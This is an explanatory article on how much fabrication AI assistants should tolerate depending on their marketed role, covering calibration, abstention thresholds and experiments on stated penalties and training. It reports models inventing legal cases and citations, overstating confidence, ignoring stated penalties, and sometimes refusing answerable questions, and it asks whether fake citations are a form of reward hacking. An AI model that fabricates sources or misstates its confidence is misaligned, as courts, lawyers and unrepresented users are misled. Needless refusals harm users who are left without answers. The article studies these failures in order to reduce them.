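# Should an AI assistant's tolerance for fabrication depend on the role it is marketed for?

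## What fabrication, calibration and a product's role mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Companies sell assistants as legal research tools, research aids, health advisers and casual companions, often on the same underlying models. Any of them can fabricate, which means presenting an invented specific, such as a case, paper, quotation or figure, as real. How much a product may fabricate is an open question in both law and engineering. Whether the limit should depend on the product's marketed role, the purpose its maker advertises it for, is also an open question.

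Suppose someone asks for a case supporting the argument that an injured passenger's claim against an airline should go ahead. A legal research tool might invent one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a court, a year and a one-line holding. A lawyer copies it into a brief, and a judge reads it. A research aid might cite a nonexistent law-review article about *Varghese*, with two authors and a volume number, which a student then includes in a literature review. A casual chatbot might mention the case in a friendly paragraph, and the reader may be the injured passenger, who has no lawyer and no case-law database to check it against.

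The *Varghese* example is real. ChatGPT invented it for lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York federal court, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database of court decisions. The lawyers were using a general chatbot for legal research, which is common. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined court orders up to October 2025, excluding those involving people who represented themselves. Most orders did not name the AI tool, but half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT. According to a passage from the same analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, people without lawyers make up the majority of the US cases and depend on free or cheap tools. Products built for legal research also hallucinate, at a rate of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

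### Fabrication and what resembles it

Researchers mostly use the term "hallucination", meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Fabrication is narrower. An error is any false statement offered as true, and a fabrication is an error about a specific thing that does not exist.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, classifies a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as a metadata error, but a real title attached to another work's authors as a fabrication, because the reference describes a work that nobody wrote. *GhostCite* (2026) has a borderline example, a conference paper cited under a title so far from the true one that two scholarly search engines found nothing. The authors and venue matched a real paper, so it counts as an error. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), however, includes blends of valid and invented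 details on its scale of fabrication severity, so the same bad reference can raise the fabrication count in one study and not in another.

An assistant can also misrepresent a real source. Citation support means that a cited source exists and contains what is attributed to it. The *Mata* filing failed both requirements. Charlotin counts ten invented authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. Misrepresentation is harder to catch than invention because a reader who looks up the case will find it. An invented quotation from a real person is still a fabrication, because the quotation itself is the invented detail. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) describes a published book, Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, that contains invented and misattributed quotations from ChatGPT and Claude.

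If a user asks for a courtroom drama, however, the assistant can cite *Varghese* as a precedent. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls such speech "performative assertions", which thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, explains as playing a character or devil's advocate. The words may be identical to those in the brief, but nobody is offering them as true.

Readers can rarely spot a fabrication by how it looks. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations at the AI conference NeurIPS, includes one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", but most fabrications are more convincing. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found real-sounding surnames from the right field, recombined into author lists that match no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Each part of such a citation looks right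 on its own. Asking the model the same question again is often a better test, because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to give a different one each time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a popular chatbot, asked for the title of one author's dissertation, gave three titles, all wrong.

### The four settings inside "tolerance"

Tolerance for fabrication sounds like a single quantity, but it covers four separate choices about a product.

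A product's maker decides how likely an answer must be to be right before the product gives it. Below that threshold, the product abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A higher threshold means fewer falsehoods but lower coverage, the share of questions that the product answers, so the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The maker also decides how much hedging to show. A hedge is any wording or number that shows the user how uncertain an answer is, from "possibly" to "60% sure". The maker then chooses whether an answer must come with no source, a link, or the exact passage. Finally, the maker decides what software or a person must check before release, such as whether *Varghese* appears in any court's records.

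These choices can partly substitute for one another. A legal tool can let the model propose doubtful citations if it looks up each one before showing it to the lawyer. A chatbot with no database has to rely on abstaining and hedging, but a hedged answer such as "possibly *Varghese*" still sends the reader looking for a case that does not exist.

Testers already vary their tolerance for fabrication by task. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge benchmark, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize declining to answer. The same firm runs a legal benchmark with the company Harvey, in which work that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination gets no credit.

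### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 90% confidence on 500 of them and gets 450 right, and it states 30% confidence on the other 500 and gets 150 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet 400 of its answers are false. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would be just as well calibrated and give only 50 false answers, but it would also lose 150 correct answers and leave half the questions unanswered.

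*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong but has no calibration error, because it always reports 0% confidence. Calibration makes it possible to set a confidence threshold. A rule such as "answer only above 90%" works only if the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Likewise, a hedge is informative only if the confidence it expresses matches the model's accuracy.

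Current models differ greatly in how readily they answer when they don't know the answer. On the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. That implies it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it failed to get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, that share was 4%.

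### Why models fabricate

The most developed explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word. A sentence that opens "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date. The model learns the format of dates because it recurs often in the training text, but the date itself follows no pattern. If the training text never gave it, some 365 continuations are about equally plausible, and fluent text will contain one of them.

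They make this exact by treating generation as a yes-or-no problem. A language model assigns a probability to any statement, so it can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff and false otherwise. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements. Where truth follows no pattern, the classifier must misjudge many statements, so the model must generate many errors even if its training text contains none.

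For arbitrary facts such as birthdays this gives a simple bound. The hallucination rate of a pretrained model is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Once-seen facts matter because they indicate how much is missing: an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes the fraction of a sample seen only once as the chance that the next draw is something new. In full, with at least 99% probability,

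error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the once-seen share, m the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for birthdays), N the number of training examples and δ the miscalibration. With a billion examples, the two middle terms together come to about one percentage point. The δ here concerns the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to whole statements. It does not measure the confidence that a finished product reports to its user.

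Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple word-pair models trained on film facts. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Deliberately repeating a small part of the training examples made calibration worse but reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

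The bound fits invented citations less well, though they are the case that most worries courts and journals. Authors publicise their work, so most papers appear many times in the training text, and few should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that invented citations arise instead because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Later training could remove much of this but removes only some, which they attribute to how models are graded. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, while a random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model,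 gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) counters that rewards for guessing cannot cause fabrication, because a model only generates text and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. That may be right about the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also generated text, and the two OpenAI models produced an abstention 1% and 52% of the time. Developers can evidently change how often a model abstains, and a confidence setting requires only that.

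Human feedback may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it as a separate explanation, because developers train models towards answers that human raters like, and an answer with references looks well supported to a rater who does not check them. Naboulsi tested part of this idea on open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. In models trained this way, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misattributed citation from 34% to 74%. In purely pretrained models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, though these rarely cite anything. Naboulsi does not claim that the reward caused the increase, since models that were simply following the request would produce the same result. Either way, the result is a concern for a research aid, because its users routinely ask for sources.

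### Where the marketed role sits

Between the model and the person reading the answer lie several layers, and only some of them carry the role.

| Layer | What it does | Does it carry the marketed role? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplies language and whatever facts pretraining left in the network | No; one model can serve a law firm and a companion app |
| Training for a product | Shifts style, caution and readiness to abstain | Only if the developer trains a version for that product |
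| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the user writes anything | Yes, in words |
| Retrieval | Searches a collection and hands documents to the model | Yes, through the choice of collection |
| Interface | Displays links, warnings and confidence labels | Yes, in what the user sees |
| Advertising | Tells buyers what the product is for | Yes, but buyers are its only audience |

Developers usually train a model's general habits once, for many products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that Anthropic uses in training to shape Claude's values and behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes that company's counterpart. The role typically enters later, when an operator, the business that builds a product on the model, writes a system prompt such as "You are a legal research assistant". According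 to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI ranks the platform's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. An operator can therefore ask for more or less caution, within limits the developer sets.

Instructions alone don't give a model knowledge it lacks. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* compared five sets of instructions. Under one set, the models often omitted the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, or wrote "n/a". Under others, they sometimes produced a DOI that was correctly formatted but invalid. Retrieval helps more because it gives the model actual documents, and checking citations against the same collection can catch a fabricated case like *Varghese* before anyone reads it.

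The text on a sales page enters the model's input only if the operator repeats it in the system prompt, so a company can start calling its chatbot a legal assistant without changing any of its answers.

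## How the cost of a mistake sets the confidence needed to answer

A company that wants its legal tool to be more careful than its chatbot has to decide how much more careful. Decision theory offers a simple way to decide if the company can put a number on the harm a wrong answer does.

### The basic rule

Score a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −L, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

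p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = (1 + L)p − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. If errors carry no penalty, t is 0 and the model should always guess. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, t is 0.5. As the penalty, L, grows, t approaches 1 without reaching it, so no finite penalty requires the model to be certain before it answers.

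Suppose three companies build products on the same model, and the model has an 80% chance of being right about some question. Kalai and colleagues used the penalties below to test models. Applying them to products here is only an illustration.

| Product | L | Threshold t | Expected score of the 80% answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 | Answer |
| Research aid | 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 | Answer |
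| Legal tool | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Abstain |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and calculate the average loss from breaking it as (1 + L) times the distance between p and t. On average, a legal tool that gives the 80% answer loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, and a chatbot that withholds it loses 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points.

Kalai and colleagues sometimes give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t, −t and 0, so at t = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. This is the same rule with t subtracted from every score. Using one value of L for every question does make a difference, because it also fixes the threshold. Artificial Analysis's net score, for example, sets L at 1 and the threshold at 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) points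 out that training a model with rewards of +1, −1 and 0 builds in the same threshold for every question. A developer who does this is training for the chatbot's row in the table, even if an operator later sells the model as a legal tool.

The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input. *The threshold model revisited* attributes a medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by the benefits and harms of treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because waiting can be fatal, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious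 lung lesion.

### The cost of an unhelpful refusal

In the malaria example, doing nothing is dangerous. The basic rule has no place for this, because it scores every abstention as 0. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark in which every question has its own error penalty, charge C points for refusing a question that the model had enough information to answer. Answering then pays when (1 + L)p − L is at least −C, which rearranges to

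p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

The paper's main setting is C = 2, meaning that a refusal loses 2 points. The legal tool's threshold then falls from 0.9 to (9 − 2)/(1 + 9) = 0.7, so it should now give the answer it is 80% confident in. That answer still loses 1 point on average, but this is better than losing 2 by refusing. The research aid's threshold falls to 0.25. The chatbot's falls below zero, so any guess scores better on average than a refusal.

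Lei and colleagues justify C by supposing that each needless refusal sends a user to customer support or another system, and that support can handle only so many people. They prove that maximizing the total score under this limit is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty for each refusal. The penalty equals the amount one more support slot would add to the total score, which economists call a shadow price. If support has spare slots, the penalty is zero and the basic rule applies again.

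C depends on the user as well as the product. A lawyer whose legal tool declines to name a case can search a case database. The injured passenger from the *Varghese* example can't, so a refusal does more harm. The passenger is also less able to catch a mistake, which raises L. The threshold could therefore move in either direction.

Once refusals carry a penalty, excessive caution harms the user, as fabrication does. Even at C = 0, the user loses the value of a correct answer. One UtilityBench question asks when a piece of evidence is hearsay. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the standard definition, and Gemini 3.6 Flash replied that it could not answer. The benchmark sets L for this question at 4.77, so the confidence threshold is about 0.83 if C is 0 and 0.48 if C is 2. A model's confidence in a textbook definition should exceed both. Another question asked for the best drug for a woman with trembling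 hands but gave no diagnosis. Sol picked a drug, and Gemini correctly declined. A company that counted only fabrications would see Gemini's medical refusal as a success but overlook its mistake on the hearsay question, and it would give a perfect record to a product that refused everything.

C can be set too high. The median question in UtilityBench has L = 2, so with C = 2 the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is at least as good as a refusal. This holds only for questions that have an answer. Half the benchmark's questions call for a refusal, which earns a point, and a model can't be certain in advance which kind of question it has been given.

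### Calibration stays fixed while the threshold moves

L and C describe what happens after an answer, while p is the probability that the answer is right, so renaming the product doesn't change p. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, it should show 80% to the lawyer, the student and the passenger. A legal tool can reasonably withhold the answer, but it can't reasonably report 95% to sound authoritative or 50% to look modest.

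Misstated confidence also lowers the score. If the legal tool reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, it gives them all because they pass its threshold of 0.9, and it loses an average of one point per answer. A chatbot that reports 40% for the same answers withholds them and misses out on an average of 0.6 points per answer.

Moon points out that if the model's beliefs stay the same, coverage can't rise as the threshold t rises, and the model can't answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. A tester can check both without seeing the model's internal probabilities. A legal version of a chatbot should therefore answer a subset of the questions the chatbot answers, if both use the same model and the same documents. A legal tool that searches a case database can properly answer more questions than the chatbot despite its higher threshold,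 because the documents raise p.

Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and found that the models' reported confidence barely changed. It shouldn't change, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But steady confidence can still be badly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-mini reported about 91% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

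A product can also hedge its answer instead of answering outright or abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call their three outcomes deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess". If a hedge makes the lawyer check the case before filing it, an error does less harm. If the hedge cut L from 9 to 3, the threshold would be 0.75, and the 80% answer would be worth giving with the hedge.

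### One threshold per product or one per question

The table above gives each product a single L, but the questions a legal tool receives vary in risk. Some only ask it to explain a term or tidy a paragraph. Suppose the tool receives ten questions and has a 70% chance of being right on each. Nine are routine, with L = 1, and the tenth asks for a citation to put in a brief, with L = 9. Assume for now that refusing has no penalty.

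- With a threshold of 0.9 throughout, the tool answers nothing and scores 0.
- With a threshold of 0.5 throughout, it answers everything. Each routine answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which makes 3.6 for the nine. The citation is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. The total is 1.6.
- With a threshold of 0.5 for the routine questions and 0.9 for the citation, it answers nine, declines one and scores 3.6.

The product-wide threshold of 0.9 is based on the worst question. A threshold based on the average penalty of 1.8 would be 0.64, and the tool would then answer every question, including the citation. Because the tool's confidence is the same on all ten questions, no single threshold can make it decline the dangerous one and answer the others.

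This advantage depends on the tool recognizing the costly question. If it declines a routine question by mistake and answers the citation question, it scores 1.2, which is worse than answering everything. If it always declines one question, it has to pick the right one more than one time in six to do better than answering everything. A direct request for a case is easy to spot, but the risk is harder to spot when a user asks an ordinary question about airline liability and the model adds *Varghese* as support.

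Setting thresholds by question also helps less as the penalty for refusing, C, rises. With C = 1, it scores 2.6, against 1.6 for answering everything. With C = 2, both score 1.6, because declining the citation question does as much harm as answering it is expected to do. The case for setting thresholds by question is therefore strongest where users who are refused can easily find the answer elsewhere, as most lawyers can.

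### Putting a number on the harm

All of this assumes that somebody knows L. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and they call assessing different harms challenging. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive L fits that ranking, so the threshold could be 0.01 or 0.99.

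UtilityBench attempts to estimate L for individual questions. Half of its 15,000 questions come from 17 existing test sets in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and half come from a collection of questions that a model should decline. Lei and colleagues used best-worst comparisons because asking a judge to rate the harm of each error on a scale would give inconsistent numbers. A judge sees four questions and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The judges are seven language models, which are told to imagine an ordinary adult who relies on a definite but wrong answer and to consider the harm that would plausibly follow.

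Two models judged each of the 18,750 sets of four, a third joined if they disagreed, and two more joined if there was still no majority. Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning many pairwise choices into one scale. The scale gives the ratios between errors, so one error might be rated five times as bad as another. The penalties run from 0.07 to 104.7. If refusing carries no penalty, the confidence needed to answer is about 7% at the lowest penalty and 99% at the highest.

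As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the students' ordering and the models' was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. To test whether the agreement went beyond both groups rating medical errors as worse than trivia errors, Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores within each source 9,999 times. No shuffle matched the real correlation, so the two groups also agree, to some extent, about which errors are worse within a single source.

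That is decent evidence for the ordering, but the thresholds also depend on an assumption. Comparisons can't show how bad an error is relative to the value of a correct answer, so Lei and colleagues set the median penalty at 2, citing research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If refusals carry no penalty, the threshold for the hearsay question would be 0.70 with a median penalty of 1 and 0.91 with a median penalty of 4. The students' rankings would be the same in each case, so they can't help to choose between these values.

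UtilityBench's imagined user is also a problem, especially when comparing marketed roles. The benchmark assumes the same "ordinary adult" asks every question, which isolates the question's effect on L but leaves out any effect of the product's audience. It therefore can't distinguish a lawyer who will check a case from a litigant who can't. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that neither penalty is constant in real use.

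Six of the seven judges are also among the models the benchmark tests. They compared questions and didn't grade each other's answers for harm, so they had little chance to favour themselves, but they may share blind spots about which errors hurt people. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, gives some reason to worry. That study cut half of the user's last message from medical conversations and asked four model judges whether the replies showed suitable uncertainty. The judges approved 66% to 84% of the replies, while one independent clinician approved 70% and a stricter one approved 52%. Those judges were rating answers, not the cost of errors. Best-worst comparisons would also cancel out a judge's leniency if it applied equally to everything, but not if it applied to one kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*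 (2026) found that agreement between model judges varies with the type of harm, and warns that adding judges doesn't guarantee reliability. In UtilityBench, more judgments did bring the models' ranking closer to the students'.

Students are also not the obvious people to judge how much harm a wrong drug dose or a false citation does. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to infer thresholds from how clinicians weigh harms. A maker of legal tools could do something similar with lawyers and judges, though it would still have to decide whose harms to count.

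### Where the rule breaks

The rule needs p, the model's chance of being right, which is often unknown. The score gives a model a reason to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that it doesn't ensure the model can estimate p accurately. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another.

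A company can correct for this by choosing its threshold on questions with known answers, but that threshold may not work as well on new questions. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the thresholds missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases. Moon found a similar problem with two sets of trivia questions. At t = 0.75, a threshold fitted on one set did worse on the other than telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". A legal tool tuned on contract questions could fail in the same way on immigration law.

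Kotte also gives the minimum share of questions a product must decline, whatever confidence threshold it uses. If the model's error rate is μ and the target error rate among its answers is α, that minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). For example, a legal tool that hallucinates on 33% of queries, the top of the range in the study that UNC Law Library cites, would have to decline at least 26% of queries to get the rate among its answers down to 10%. It could decline that few only if it would have answered every one of them wrongly.

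When p is unknown, one option is to use a range. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) trains several variants of a model on the same data and records the lowest and highest probability that any variant gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers it couldn't rule out. This shows disagreement that an average would hide, but the basic version doesn't include L, so it applies the same rule to a pub quiz and a court filing. Comparing the range with t only partly solves this. A range of 0.6 to 0.95 is above a chatbot's threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't determine whether a legal tool with a threshold of 0.9 should answer unless the maker decides to go by the lower end.

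The rule also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on one person. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a mistake about an elevator's capacity, which endangers the passengers rather than the person who asked. A false citation wastes the time of the court and the other side. Suppose that of the legal tool's L = 9, only 1 falls on the lawyer who asked. For the lawyer, the 80% answer is worth +0.6 and the tool should give it, but counting everyone's losses, it is worth −1. A company that tunes its product to please its customers will tend towards the lower threshold. Sometimes the company's own investors bear the loss. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, recall that Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after Google's Bard chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet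 outside the solar system. A maker can include such losses in L, but the formula doesn't specify whose losses to count.

The rule treats an answer as one claim that is right or wrong. A research summary might contain ten claims, each 95% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A research aid with a threshold of 75% would withhold the whole summary, even though each claim would pass on its own.

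Goren and colleagues instead apply the threshold to each claim separately. Their system splits a draft into claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each. For any claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that passes. If the model's confidence in the day of Amelia Earhart's birth is too low, the text can still give the year. Across five models and two test sets, this balanced accuracy and detail better than deleting the doubtful claims, by up to 36% on their measure.

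The method suits biographies and literature summaries better than citations. "Courts have allowed similar claims" is vaguer than *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and more likely to be true, but a lawyer can't cite it.

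## Whether models change their answers when told the stakes or the role

A confidence threshold has no effect until some part of the product applies it. The easiest method is to describe the stakes in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. An operator who writes a role into a system prompt relies on the model's judgment in much the same way. Developers can also train a version of the model for each level of risk, or filter its answers with separate software. Researchers have tried all three methods, though mostly with stated penalties rather than job titles.

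### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They asked each question on its own and then with the scoring rule attached, a format they call an open rubric. The rule expressed thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as credit for abstaining. These thresholds are equivalent to error penalties (L) of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

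All but one model abstained more as the threshold rose, and stating the penalty also improved the models' scores. The table gives the share of questions each model got right minus the share it got wrong, which is the score at L = 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
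| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

At higher stakes, the models abstained far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A score below zero at L = 9 means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right.

In the consistency check in the last column, the model answers the question twice, independently, and compares the answers. If they agree, the product gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. This raised every model's score at every stated penalty. It also worked when the prompt didn't mention a penalty, raising GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, a bigger gain than stating the penalty alone produced.

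The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it withholds some correct answers. On plain SimpleQA, it lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%. A developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave the check out, which is why Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state their scoring rules. When the stated rule gave no credit for abstaining, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

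Getting a model to guess is much easier than getting it to hold back. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when asked them plainly, but on 1.5% when the prompt gave credit only for correct answers and asked for a best guess. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. An operator who tells a companion app to always give its best answer could undo most of the caution the developer trained into the model.

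### Models that ignored the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models barely responded to stated penalties for wrong answers. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The prompt told each model to maximize its expected reward, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure or more.

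The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On MedQA, they never abstained in about 70,000 responses. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, and at L = 25 even a 6% error rate means an average loss of 0.56 points per question. In response to one arithmetic question at L = 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then gave a figure anyway, which the benchmark marked wrong.

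The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues. The 11 models got 85% to 96% of the arithmetic right, so they had few questions to decline until the penalty became large. On SimpleQA, the four newer models got only 37% to 71% right. MedQA is also multiple choice, so a plausible answer is always available, whereas on SimpleQA the model has to produce a name or date from memory. The GPQA results support this. Those questions are much harder, and GPT-4o's abstention rate on them rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at L = 100, while DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

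GPT-5-mini abstains far more often than the older o4-mini, so some newer models already tend to abstain, and a prompt can strengthen that tendency.

Wording seems a weaker explanation, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they stated penalties in a small side test. It could matter because credit for abstaining equals the threshold, so a model can compare it directly with its own confidence, whereas it must first convert a penalty of 25 points into a threshold of 96%.

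A third experiment also used hard questions and found an effect. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PopQA, a question set heavy on obscure facts. Its prompt asked for a confidence score, announced the payoffs and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 53% to 36%.

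That is a large change, but it still falls short of what the prompt's scoring rule requires. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining +0.4, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 0.7. At a 36% error rate, an answer earned about 0.29 on average, less than the 0.4 for saying "I don't know". In all three experiments, then, models given only a prompt still answered too often when errors were heavily penalized, but the results differ on whether the prompt changed their behavior at all.

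Some of the failure occurs when models turn confidence into action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied this step in six small open models. They described a case, such as a student who might drop out, and asked for a probability without mentioning stakes. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same case, said how bad it would be to intervene needlessly or to fail to intervene, and asked for a probability and a decision.

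When asked for a direct answer, the models chose an action that contradicted the probability they gave in the same response in a quarter to a half of cases. Reasoning step by step reduced these contradictions to 5–8% in three of the six models. The probabilities also shifted with the cost of an intervention, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation, although that cost has no bearing on whether the student leaves. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed with the penalty in the models they tested, so the shift in probabilities may be mainly a weakness of small models.

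### Training a version for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that instructions can't undo thousands of training steps that rewarded any answer over none, so they changed the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward and leaves the rest of the procedure almost untouched:

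1. Choose one error penalty, L, for the whole training run.
2. Give the model a batch of problems, with an instruction that it may reply "I don't know".
3. Have it produce eight responses to each problem.
4. Score each response: +1 if correct, 0 for "I don't know", −L if wrong and −L/2 if the response is malformed.
5. Adjust the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely, and repeat with the next batch.

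Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, five times on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a different penalty each time.

| L in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
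| 10 | 62.9% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Going from no penalty to L = 1 removes almost half the errors and loses less than one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising L from 5 to 10 prevents 2.5 errors per hundred questions but loses 19 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least 7.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true for a court filing, but it wouldn't be for a casual question.

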